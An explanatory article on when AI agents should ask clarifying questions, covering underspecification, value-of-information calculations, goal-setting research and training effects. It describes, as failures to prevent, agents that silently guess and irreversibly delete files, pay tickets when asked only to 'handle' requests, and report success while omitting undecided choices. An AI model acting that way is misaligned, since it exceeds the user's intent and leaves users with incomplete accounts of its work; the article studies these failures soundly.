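# Clarifying Questions and Collaborative Task Specification by AI Agents

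## What it means for an AI agent to help set its own task

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model can write text and also use tools to read files, run commands, send messages or move money. People give agents tasks in ordinary language and tend to leave out details. The agent can fill the gaps itself or consult the user. When it asks the user a question, offers options or proposes a draft plan, it helps decide what its task is. Psychologists have studied a similar situation between managers and employees for decades under the name "participative goal setting".

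Suppose a user types "delete the old log files on the server". Log files are records that programs keep of their own activity, such as visits, errors and logins. They fill disks, but occasionally someone badly needs one after a break-in or for an audit. The request leaves at least three things open. "Old" might mean a month old or two years old, "the server" might be any of several machines, and the user has not mentioned a backup, without which deleted files often can't be recovered.

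The agent has five main ways to respond:

- It can guess silently. It picks thirty days and the machine it happens to be logged into, deletes the files and reports that the job is done.
- It can look the answer up. The organisation may have a written rule on how long to keep logs, and the agent can read it without bothering anyone.
- It can state an assumption, which means announcing an interpretation and acting on it without waiting for an answer: "I am taking 'old' to mean older than 90 days." The user can object, but a deletion takes seconds and the objection may come too late.
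- It can ask a clarifying question, a question put to the user to learn what the task is: "How far back do you still need the logs?"
- It can make an approval request. Here the agent has already chosen its action and asks only whether it may go ahead: "May I delete these 412 files?"

Clarifying questions are easy to confuse with approval requests, in which the agent has already interpreted the task and asks only for permission to act. For example, if an agent told to delete old files decides for itself what "old" means, a user who approves the deletion of 412 files may never notice that last year's login records are among them. Which response from the agent is best depends on how disruptive an interruption would be and how much harm a mistake would do.

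### When a request is underspecified

A request is underspecified when the available context does not settle which actions the user wants. This definition follows *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026), which defines the term for agents that call tools. "Context" means the text a language model has available when it produces its next step: the user's words, any standing instructions, the tools' documentation, and the output of earlier commands. A request can therefore stop being underspecified as the agent works. For example, "delete the old logs" may become definite once the agent opens a file that says how long to keep logs.

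Underspecification is therefore different from ambiguity, as She and colleagues point out. Ambiguity belongs to the language. "Old" can mean created long ago or superseded by a newer version, and it keeps both senses whatever the context. But if every superseded file on the server is also more than two years old, and nothing else is, both readings pick out the same files and the agent has nothing to ask about. The reverse case, in which the wording is clear but information is missing, is probably more common. For example, "Delete all log files created before 1 January on the web server" still leaves open what to do about the backup. An agent facing an ambiguous word can list the readings and let the user pick one, whereas an agent facing missing information first has to notice that something is missing.

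One way to notice what an agent has added to a task is to trace each part of its planned action back to a source. She and colleagues built a guardrail that does this, a checking program that sits between the model and its tools. Before each action, it takes in the chosen tool, the values the agent has filled in, the user's request, the tool's documentation and the history of earlier steps, and returns a verdict of "aligned" or "misaligned". ("Misaligned" here means only that the action departs from what the user intended, not that the agent is malicious.) For the log files, the check would probably find that a deletion tool is relevant to the request, but that the thirty-day cutoff cannot be traced to the user's words or to anything the agent has read. It would also find that the context supports more than one reading, since a reading that includes a backup fits just as well. In their example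 of this last kind of failure, a user tells an agent to "handle" some pending requests and the agent pays overdue tickets, although rejecting the requests or simply notifying the user would also have fitted the instruction.

The evaluation ran the guardrail with 11 language models on two sets of test tasks and compared it with a baseline in which a language model judges each action without such a procedure. On misaligned runs in Agent-SafetyBench, the error rate was 2.1% with the guardrail, down from 44.3%. In WorkBench it was 18.7%, down from 32.4%. On successful WorkBench runs, the guardrail intervened 13.0% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the baseline. These figures pool wrong tools, wrong values and unjustified readings, so they do not measure the detection of underspecified requests alone. They suggest that a good part of the problem can be checked, but that an explicit search for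 missing support still goes wrong on nearly one in five misaligned runs on WorkBench.

### Degrees of participation

Asking a question is a fairly modest way for an agent to help set its own task. An agent that merely receives a task officially has no part in setting it, though if it silently guesses the cutoff, it makes a decision about the task that nobody else hears about. An agent that asks for missing facts has a small part, since it learns the details of the user's goal without changing it. An agent that offers options has a larger part. It might propose deleting everything past 90 days, compressing the files where they are, or moving them to cheaper storage, and a user who sees three options will often choose among those three. An agent has the largest part when it proposes a goal or contests the one it received. After looking around the server, it might report that a single misconfigured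 program writes most of the logs, and suggest repairing that program and leaving the old files alone.

At each successive degree, more of the specification comes from the agent. The specification covers the goal, the constraints on reaching it and the limits of the agent's authority. The user can still have the final say. For example, an agent can argue against deleting any files and then delete them when the user insists.

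Computer scientists had formal models of how an agent can help set its own task before language-model agents were in common use. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, start from an agent that receives an order. It may adopt the order and drop its current goals, adapt its previous goal to the order, or refuse. For a fuller range of responses, they borrow the Elementary Pragmatic Model, which psychiatrists developed as a tool for family therapy. If A is the set of options the agent favours and B is the set the other party proposes, every conceivable option falls into one of four regions: in both, in A only, in B only, or in neither. A "relational style" is a rule about which regions remain after the conversation. Each region is either kept or dropped, so there are 2⁴ = 16 styles.

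In the log file example, the agent favours compressing or archiving the files, the user proposes archiving or deleting them, and nobody has mentioned buying a bigger disk. An agent with the accepting style becomes willing to archive or delete, as the user proposed. One with the sharing style keeps only archiving, which both sides wanted. One with the maintaining style sticks to compressing or archiving. Another style rejects everything either party suggested and opts for the bigger disk, which De Giacomo and Lespérance regard as a creative choice. They grant that this behaviour would be strange in a virtual assistant and suits a companion or a game character better.

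The model is descriptive, so it doesn't establish which style an agent on a production server should have. In the model, both sets of options are also known from the start. But when a request is underspecified, the agent does not yet know all of B, and it can ask a clarifying question to find out what B contains.

### Assigned and participative goals among people

An assigned goal is one that someone sets for another person to carry out, as when a manager tells a clerk to finish twenty schedules by noon. In participative goal setting, the manager and the clerk agree on the number together. Many organisational theorists of the 1950s and 1960s expected participation to work better, on the intuition that people try harder for a goal they helped to choose. Psychologists use the term goal commitment for this determination to reach a goal and unwillingness to abandon it. The intuition is hard to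 test because a clerk who has a say may agree to a different number from the one the manager would have imposed, and a harder goal can raise output on its own. A fair test therefore has to compare assigned and participative goals of equal difficulty.

By the 1980s, two groups of researchers had reached opposite results on whether participation in setting a goal affects commitment and performance. Gary Latham's experiments indicated that it made no substantial difference, while Miriam Erez's indicated that it did. In 1988 the two published four experiments they had designed together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. They had first reviewed each other's procedures and found differences missing from the published method sections. The most important was how the experimenter assigned a goal. Christopher Castille compares the two scripts in *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from the Society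 for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Latham's experimenters thanked participants, told them which company had commissioned the work and why, and called the goal "difficult but attainable". Erez's experimenters gave only a target score and a time limit. Participation appeared to have a strong effect when compared with Erez's curt instructions, but it had no advantage in commitment or performance over Latham's approach, which the researchers called "tell and sell". Several other differences, including whether people were asked to set their own goals beforehand, affected commitment but not performance. Because the scripts also differed in courtesy and encouragement, the reasons given may not account for the whole effect.

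If a well-explained order motivates people about as well as a shared decision, any further benefit of participation must come from something other than motivation, and later work examined what people know. Scully, Kirkpatrick and Locke (1995), in *Locus of Knowledge as a Determinant of the Effects of Participation*, varied whether the manager or the employee held the facts the task required. Locke, Alavi and Wagner (1997), in *Participation in Decision Making*, treated participation as an exchange of information and considered this a greater benefit than any increase in motivation. Consulting a clerk doesn't improve a manager's decision if the manager already has every relevant fact, but it can help much more if the manager doesn't know, for example, that the noon deadline falls in the busiest hour of the day. The information would help just as much if the clerk didn't care about the goal.

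Participation can also change how people feel about the process. Roberson, Moye and Locke (1999), in *Identifying a missing link between participation and satisfaction*, had 235 undergraduates do a class-scheduling task three times, with goals that were assigned, self-set or participative. In their statistical model, the participation that students perceived affected their satisfaction through procedural justice, the sense that the procedure was fair. Greater satisfaction does not necessarily make people more productive.

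### The agent in the employee's place

In the comparison with AI, the agent corresponds to the employee and the user to the manager. The agent has to do the work and may or may not have had a say in it. The curt order would be "Delete the old log files on the server". The order with reasons would be something like "The disk is nearly full and the auditors want the last twelve months, so delete the old log files".

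The example also shows where findings about people need care when applied to agents. When a person has to reach a given score, a friendly explanation doesn't change the target, so the 1988 experiments could provide evidence about motivation. For the agent, the explanation changes the target by adding a twelve-month cutoff. That added information can explain why the agent does better with the longer instruction, without assuming that the reasons encouraged it. The work on the location of knowledge applies more easily, because the agent and the user each have facts the other needs. The agent can list the files, their dates and sizes, and the programs still writing to them. The user knows about the audit and about the colleague who is halfway through debugging last month's crash.

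The analogy is loose in other respects. A language model has no job to resent, no wage and no standing among colleagues, so the most familiar explanations of why a curt order puts people off don't obviously apply to it. The word "commitment" also has a different meaning. In the logic that De Giacomo and Lespérance use, an agent's commitments are the goals it actually pursues. These goals are consistent with one another and with what the agent knows, and higher-priority goals override lower ones. This definition doesn't require determination in the psychologist's sense. "Persistence" is the safer term for agents, meaning the observable tendency to keep pursuing a task and its constraints over time and under pressure, whatever its cause.

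Memory is another difference, and perhaps a larger one. An employee who agreed on a target on Monday remembers the meeting on Thursday. A model often begins a new session without the earlier conversation in its context, so it has access to Monday's agreement only if a person or a program has stored a record and put it back. She and colleagues therefore treat long-term memory as one more source that may or may not be available. The agent receives the record as text. "We agreed to keep twelve months" and "keep twelve months" give it the same limit, and tests of persistence would have to show whether the first wording makes an agent keep to the limit any longer.

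The roles can also reverse during a single task. Once the agent has drafted a plan and the user amends it, the user is taking part in someone else's proposal. Findings about fairness and satisfaction may then apply better to the user than to the agent, though an experiment on students and class schedules is quite different from a person reviewing a list of files.

### Three effects to keep apart

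Goal-setting researchers also had to separate the possible effects of participation. The technical report *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance* lists three things that participation supposedly increases in people (understanding of the task, satisfaction with it and effort on it) and cites different studies for each. When an AI agent helps set its own task, the possible effects are better information, greater persistence by the agent and greater commitment by the user.

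The most obvious benefit of asking is better information. The agent asks how far back the logs must go, the user answers "twelve months", and the agent deletes the right files. Any agent with that answer in its context could do the same, even if the user had volunteered it.

If helping to set a task also made an agent more persistent in keeping to its terms, that would be a separate effect. Suppose the agent may delete only files more than twelve months old. Three hours into a larger clean-up, with the disk still filling, an agent that had worked out this limit with the user would keep to it, while an agent given the same limit as an order would start deleting newer files.

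Greater commitment is an effect on the user. A user who has thought the rule through with the agent stands by it, checks the list of files, and does not reverse the decision the next morning. That could happen even if participation did not change which files the agent deleted.

One successful clean-up may involve better information, persistence by the agent and commitment by the user. If an agent that asked spares the audit records and an agent that guessed deletes them, the information gained by asking could explain the difference on its own. To test for persistence, an experimenter has to give two agents the same limit in the same detail, one through an order and the other through an exchange, and compare how long each keeps to it. Measuring the user's commitment requires observing the user as well.

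## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask a clarifying question when it expects the answer to improve its next action by more than the question costs. That expected improvement is the value of information, a concept that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take from Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book on decision theory and apply to language-model agents. Slightly simplified, their rule is:

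V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) · V(b | y) − V(b)

Ask q if VoI(q) > c

θ is one thing the user might want, and b(θ) is the probability the agent assigns to it. U(θ, a) is how good the outcome would be if the user wants θ and the agent takes action a. The first sum runs over every θ, and "max" picks the best action, so V(b) is the expected value of acting now. In the second line, q is a question, y is one possible answer, and p(y | q, b) is the probability of getting that answer. V(b | y) is the expected value of the best action after the agent has heard y and updated its probabilities. The sum in this line runs over every possible answer. c is the cost of asking, which covers the user's time, the delay and any annoyance, in the same units as U.

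If several questions pass the test, the agent asks the one whose value most exceeds its cost, updates its probabilities and repeats the calculation. It acts once no remaining question is worth its cost.

### The log files in numbers

Suppose a user types "delete the old log files on the server" and there are two servers. The agent assigns a probability of 0.8 that the user means the web server and 0.2 that they mean the mail server. Deleting the right files scores 10 points, and deleting the wrong ones, with no backup, scores −30.

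If the agent acts now, it should pick the web server, and its expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2. If it asks first and the user answers correctly, it scores 10 whichever server the user meant. The answer is therefore worth 8 points, so a question is worth asking if the penalty for asking it is less than 8 points.

Now suppose the server keeps deleted files for a month, so a wrong deletion can be reversed and the job is still worth 4 points. Acting now is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 points, so asking is better only if it lowers the job's value by less than 1.2 points.

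| | Permanent deletion | Recoverable deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Right server | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong server | −30 | 4 |
| Expected value of acting now | 2 | 8.8 |
| Value after a correct answer | 10 | 10 |
| Most the question may cost | 8 | 1.2 |
| Confidence needed to skip a question costing 1 | 97.5% | 83.3% |

The agent is equally unsure in both columns. In this example, the value of the question is the probability of picking the wrong server times the gap between a right and a wrong deletion, which is 0.2 × 40 = 8 in the first column and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 in the second. A rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" uses only the probability, so an agent following it would ask too rarely before permanent deletions and too often before recoverable ones.

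An agent can also reduce its need to ask by making its actions easier to reverse. It could move the files to a holding folder and delete them a month later, but that only helps if somebody notices a mistake in time. If the user notices three times out of four and the loss is otherwise permanent, a wrong choice is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−30) = −4.5 on average, and the value of the question goes back up from 1.2 to 2.9.

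The agent can also do nothing, which here is worth 0. Once its confidence in the web server falls below 75%, permanent deletion has a negative expected value. It should then leave the files alone unless it can ask, in which case the answer is worth the full 10 points.

A question is worth less when the answer may be wrong. Suppose the user confuses the two servers one time in ten. If the user answers "web server", the agent should delete. If the user answers "mail server", the agent's confidence that it's the mail server rises only to about 69%. That is too low for a permanent deletion, so the agent should hold off or check again. The value of the first question falls from 8 to 4.6.

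An informative answer has no value to an agent if it wouldn't change what the agent does. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) proves a version of this for messages between language models, where a query can identify the recipient well and still have no value if the best message stays the same. In the log files example, the agent might ask which program wrote the files, but it has no reason to ask if it would delete them whatever the answer.

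### LookOut and assistance games

Researchers faced the same decision long before language-model agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Based on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

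Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

and the expressions for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Plotted against p, each option is a straight line. Asking is usually less bad than acting when the user wants nothing, and a little worse than acting when the user does want the service. So unless questions are very costly, asking is the best option over some middle range of p. The ends of that range are two thresholds. Below the lower one LookOut waits, above the upper one it acts, and in between it asks. The last row of the log-file table gives the upper threshold for each kind of deletion.

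The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is deep in another task, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so the threshold for opening one rises. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold drops. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the thresholds directly.

Horvitz also recommends that a system do less when unsure, provided it does the smaller job correctly. When LookOut could not find a definite time in a message, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, if an agent knew which server the user meant but not which log files counted as "old", it could delete those from five years ago, which are presumably old by any definition, and ask about the rest.

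LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since the user could close an unwanted window in a second. The paper has data on how long people read a message before they want help, but no test of whether the thresholds led to good decisions.

In LookOut, the designer or the user supplies the utilities. In an assistance game, the machine starts without knowing what the person values. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines such a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. Because the reward is shared, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, without a designer adding either as a separate goal. If the game allows questions, asking one is an action like any other, and the robot takes it when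 the expected gain in shared reward exceeds the reward lost by asking.

The robot also learns from what the human does without being asked. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that how far the robot should revise its beliefs after one human action depends on the human's whole policy, meaning everything they would have done in other circumstances. For example, if a user always writes "the mail server" when they mean the mail server, then plain "the server" is strong evidence that they mean the other machine, but it is no evidence if the user never names machines. The agent therefore needs a model of the user to interpret the request, and that model may be wrong.

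### An agent that is sure of the wrong thing

The most serious objection to the rule is that the agent calculates the value of a question from its own beliefs. If it is confident in a wrong model of the user, it sees no reason to ask.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to the web server, but users who phrase the request this way mean the web server only 60% of the time. With permanent deletion, the agent values the question at 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 points, less than the 1 point deducted for asking, so by its own calculation it is right to act without asking every time. Acting actually yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 points on average, while asking would yield 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent does 15 points worse per request than if it had asked.

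The problem is worse if the true reading isn't on the agent's list. The user may have meant a third machine that the agent has never heard of. That reading has probability zero in the calculation, so the chance of discovering it adds nothing to the estimated value of any question.

The fault lies in the probabilities rather than the rule, and better ones would fix it, but the agent can't use the rule to find out that its probabilities are bad. One safeguard is to require the agent to request approval before every permanent deletion, however sure it is. This doesn't depend on the agent's model of the user, but it causes many unnecessary interruptions and provides little protection if the user approves a long list of files without reading it. The rule's usefulness in practice therefore depends a lot on how well the agent can estimate the numbers it uses.

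### Asking the model for the numbers

Dong and colleagues get the numbers for the formula by prompting a language model. The model assigns probabilities to a list of things the user might want, then proposes a few questions with a small set of possible answers. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer if they wanted each thing on the list, and re-estimates the probabilities after each possible answer. A program puts these estimates into the formula and either picks the best question or stops asking.

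Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one task, the agent played Twenty Questions with 100 animals, where a correct guess was worth 1 point, and diagnosed patients from a list of 15 diseases, where a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In the others, it predicted which flight a user would prefer and shopped for products after the experimenters removed details from the request. They compared the method with agents that asked no questions, asked a fixed number, decided for themselves when to stop, or kept asking until their stated confidence passed a threshold.

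Two dialogues show how the stakes affect when to stop asking questions. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 points. In the medical dialogue, a rule that stops at 90% confidence would have ended after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information method estimated the value of continuing at 0.70, went on to the thirteenth question and changed the diagnosis to constipation. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions with the right animal, though it was only 55% confident, while the confidence rule would have continued to the seventeenth question.

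The paper reports that the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Because it doesn't always win, its main advantage is that nobody has to tune a threshold for each task. With GPT-4.1 and a very low question cost, it scored 14.14 on the combined guessing and diagnosis task, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold, but an agent that used every available question scored 14.40. With Gemini, it had its largest lead, 5.01 against 3.65, at a question cost of 0.05. At 0.10 it fell behind a tuned threshold, 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked a question would have scored 0. The model's probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, and mistakes about diseases carried a larger penalty.

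The experimenters also gave the agent the value of each outcome and the penalty for each question. A user who asks an agent to delete some log files gives it neither. The agent would have to estimate how much worse it is to lose the mail server's records than to leave the clean-up unfinished, and this test doesn't show that it can.

A simpler approach asks the model only how unclear the request is. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) notes that an agent may have low confidence because the task is hard, in which case it should proceed carefully, or because the user left something out, in which case it should ask. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between the two, so Matsnev's prompt has the model separately report its confidence in the chosen action and its uncertainty about the request at each step. The uncertainty score ranges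 from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and the agent has to ask if it is 0.5 or above.

Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which had details removed, and scored them by F1. F1 combines precision (the share of the agent's clarification requests that came on incomplete tasks) with recall (the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked). Averaged across the models, F1 was 0.46 on the shopping tasks and 0.68 on the household tasks, compared with 0.18 and 0.39 for agents that reported a single confidence score.

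Those gains are less impressive when compared with an agent that asks every time. With half the tasks incomplete, such an agent has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. On the shopping tasks, only one of the five models, GLM-4.7, scored higher (0.76). GPT-5.1 scored 0.15 because it asked on only about a tenth of the incomplete tasks. The new prompt also told the model to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option, while the other agents' prompts had a single line about seeking clarification. Some of the improvement may come from those extra instructions rather than from adding a second number.

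The best threshold varied a lot between models. On the household tasks, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 lifted DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. GPT-5.1 also succeeded less often than it predicted on every benchmark and with every prompt. The second number doesn't measure stakes, so an agent would treat an unspecified shirt colour the same way as an unspecified server.

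Matsnev also found that agents finished slightly fewer tasks as the prompts demanded more self-assessment. Average success fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.8% when the agent could also see its earlier scores, and to 27.0% with the second number added. He attributes the decline to agents using some of their reasoning to debate the request, which leaves less for the task. Each condition had one run of 100 tasks, so a gap of 0.8 points could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.1's fall from 32.1% to 19.2% on a set of simulated websites. Matsnev expects that training models to separate the two kinds of uncertainty would work better than prompting them to.

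### Comparing programs

Programming tasks offer evidence beyond the model's self-assessment, because an agent can run the programs it writes. ClarifyGPT (Mu et al., 2024) samples several programs from the same request and runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs disagree, it treats the request as unclear and writes questions about the differences.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONTRA* that programs can also disagree because one of them has a bug. They re-tested ClarifyGPT with four models on 419 underspecified and 80 complete programming tasks from ClarifyCodeBench, a benchmark by an overlapping group of researchers. The benchmark lists the questions an agent ought to ask. On average, only 16.6% of ClarifyGPT's questions matched a listed question that it had not already asked, and its questions covered 28.3% of those listed. Coverage was 37.4% with GPT-5-mini but only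 17.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. ClarifyGPT can also miss an ambiguity when a model makes the same unstated assumption in every sample, because the programs then agree and it asks nothing. This is another case of the confident wrong model.

CONTRA, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, first collects a broad list of candidate questions and writes two plausible answers to each. A language model removes questions that are irrelevant to how the program should behave or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, CONTRA writes two groups of three programs, one group for each answer, and runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs in a group produce it. CONTRA keeps the question if the two groups have different stable outputs on at least one input. The agent then picks from the questions CONTRA kept,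 one at a time, taking the user's earlier answers into account.

Suppose a user wants a program that lists the oldest log files, and the agent is unsure how to order files with the same date. It would write three programs that sort ties by name and three that sort them by size. If the two groups output different lists, the question might be worth asking. If the lists match on every test input, CONTRA drops the question, although an untested input might have produced different lists.

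In terms of the formula, CONTRA checks whether an answer would change the action. If it wouldn't, the question has no value. But CONTRA doesn't estimate how likely each answer is or how much the difference matters, so a question whose answer changes only trivial formatting passes as easily as one whose answer changes which files a program deletes.

With a limit of five questions per task, CONTRA's average precision was 45.4% and its recall was 38.0%. Its F1 was 41.2%, compared with 27.3% for the best alternative. The program comparison contributed only part of this gain, and much of the rest apparently came from reading the request and using earlier answers. When Fang and colleagues removed the comparison for GPT-5-mini, F1 fell from 35.4% to 32.6%, because the agent found more of the listed questions but also asked more unnecessary ones. Removing the check for questions that the request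 already answers cut F1 to 29.1%, and removing the step that takes earlier answers into account cut it to 26.7%.

Better questions also made little difference to the finished programs. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of programs passed the benchmark's tests after CONTRA's questions and 64.0% after ClarifyGPT's, even though ClarifyGPT's questions were far less precise. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, CONTRA reached 57.3%, compared with 56.1% when the model decided whether to ask.

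Using six programs per candidate question takes a lot of computing. A less compute-intensive version selects a question before testing it, which cut the number of candidates to check by 66% to 96%. F1 changed by less than two points for three of the models, but fell from 50.5% to 35.7% for Gemini.

Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that looks for unsettled choices after the agent has finished. In their demonstration, a user asks for support for Brotli, a compression format, in a Python library. The agent adds it and reports success. The plugin then lists five decisions that the user never made, including that the library now advertises every compression format its dependency can handle, not just Brotli. This is like stating assumptions after the work is done, which is reasonable for code that a developer can still change but would be no use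 for deleted files. On 40 tasks from real software projects, a separate model that reviewed the changes found 116 of the 262 listed decisions that were missing from the agent's own account.

### Interruption budgets

A developer can also limit how many questions the agent may ask, instead of assigning a penalty to each one. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit an interruption budget. It covers only optional questions, so identity checks and confirmations that company policy requires don't count toward it. When the budget runs out, the system blocks further optional questions and instructs the agent to continue with sensible defaults.

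They tested eight models on retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks, with simulated users who mostly revealed details only when asked. To compare questions of different quality, they gave each one a cost:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

A language model rates how easy each question is to read (r, up to 20) and how worthwhile it is to ask (v, up to 10). A question that scores 16 and 8 has a cost of 1.4, while one with the lowest possible scores has a cost of 3. To check this measure, two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they judged the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time.

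Budgets of one, two and three questions cut this cost by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively. Average task scores fell by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points from 49.4 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues describe this as keeping 86–94% of the reward, but agents earned much of that reward without asking anything. The budgets preserved 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking. Questions beyond the third helped less relative to their cost, adding 1.8 points per unit compared with 3.5 for questions overall. On a separate set of research tasks, where users held up to 20 clues, budgets saved only 15.6% of the cost and lowered the score by 3.1 points.

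Simply telling the agent to ask sparingly reduced the cost by 16%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the value-of-information method, but it did not reduce the cost. When they ran it under the same budgets on three models, it asked as many questions as the plain budgeted agent and scored 4.6 points lower at equal cost.

That result is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, and Zhang and colleagues limit the finding to their own adaptation. Their version asked a question if the answer was likely to raise the probability of the leading interpretation by more than about 0.27. It left out the value of the outcomes, so it measured how much the agent would learn, not how much better it would act. The model's estimates were also poor. Among the questions that passed the threshold, the estimated gain did not correlate with the independent rating of how worthwhile the question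 was.

A question budget doesn't account for stakes either. An agent allowed one question might ask whether the user wants a summary afterwards, and then have to guess which server to clean. Each question also uses up a chance to ask later, and the agent would have to weigh that before knowing what will come up. The budget also counts messages, and the average message contained about two questions, so an agent can ask more by bundling them.

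Zhang and colleagues added a review step to help agents use the budget well. Before the agent sends a question, a second call to the same model checks it against a word-for-word record of the user's earlier answers and a running summary of the task. It can approve, replace or block the question. The review step cut the attention cost by a further 13% and the score by less than a point. It removed 20% of the lowest-rated questions and only 5% of the highest-rated. With neither the record nor the summary, it lowered both the score and the rated value of the questions at equal attention cost. With only the summary, it lowered neither, but it improved the questions less than with both.

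The review step also made the kind of mistake the wrong-model objection predicts. In the shopping tasks, it mistook options listed on a product page for preferences the user had already expressed, and blocked the questions that would have settled them. The simulated user withheld about seven requirements on average, and even agents with no limit discovered only 31% of them. The review step lowered that share further. When Zhang and colleagues required a documented reason for each block, agents recovered most of the lost information and scores on three models rose by 5.2 points. This fix did not carry over to the retail tasks during development.

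The best question budget depends on the model and the user. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of attention as any of the other six models. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues valued one unit of attention at three points of task score, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. With a budget of one question, the review step raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11.7 points when simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions.

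## Why models guess and how they are trained to ask

An agent may not follow even a good rule for when to ask if its model has learned to answer straight away. That habit seems to come largely from training. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, a person or another model compares two replies to the same message, and the training makes replies like the preferred one more likely.

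### How rating single replies favours guessing

In preference training, a rater normally sees the conversation so far and two possible replies, but not what happens next. Suppose a user asks for a command to delete the old log files on the server. One reply gives a command for the web server, and the other asks which server the user means. The first looks more complete, and the rater never finds out that the user meant the mail server. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that models guess because raters judge replies without seeing what follows, though they did not test this explanation directly.

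Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found some evidence that preference training makes models worse at asking clarifying questions. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of machine-generated preference data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. This count includes every kind of question, even a polite offer of more help. They also trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, saving ten copies during supervised fine-tuning and ten during preference training. They then compared the copies' replies with what human supporters had written at the same points in emotional-support chats. Supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect, but the longer preference training went on, the less the model's clarifying questions matched the places where people had asked one (a correlation of −0.78). The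 frequency of clarifying questions was under 1% both before and after preference training, too low to show a decline.

Benchmarks probably also encourage guessing. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) observe in *CollabLLM* that most evaluation covers fully automated tasks with no user involved. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software bugs. Experts rated how much information each bug report lacked, and the benchmark's makers left out the worst cases. An agent scores by writing code that passes the tests and has nobody to ask, so a developer training for a high score has no reason to teach it to ask questions.

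Logs of real conversations are consistent with this account. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label turns in chats with OpenAI models. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users clarified in 6% of theirs. In 45% of turns, the assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. People playing the assistant in a comparison dataset also clarified in only 2% of turns, so that rate alone doesn't set the models apart. But users corrected the models in 18% of their turns and the human assistants in only 3%, though some of that gap may come from differences in the tasks. Misunderstandings also tended to cluster, with the chance that a user's message tried to fix one rising from 12% at the start of a conversation to 30% right after another such message.

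These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, but current models do ask. GPT-6 Astra did so in the interruption-budget tests, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask for clarification. Telling an older model to ask did not work well. In the 2023 study, instructing GPT-3.5 to ask questions where appropriate raised follow-up questions from 11% to 42% of its replies, well above the human rate of 28%, but barely improved their timing. Researchers have since tried to train models directly on when to ask, mostly using models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

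### Judging a question by what follows

The most direct fix is to let the conversation continue before rating the reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi do this with several simulated users who all send the same request but expect different answers. If the model asks a question, each simulated user replies and the model then gives a final answer. The question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. A direct answer is scored the same way and wins ties, so that the model doesn't learn to ask needless questions.

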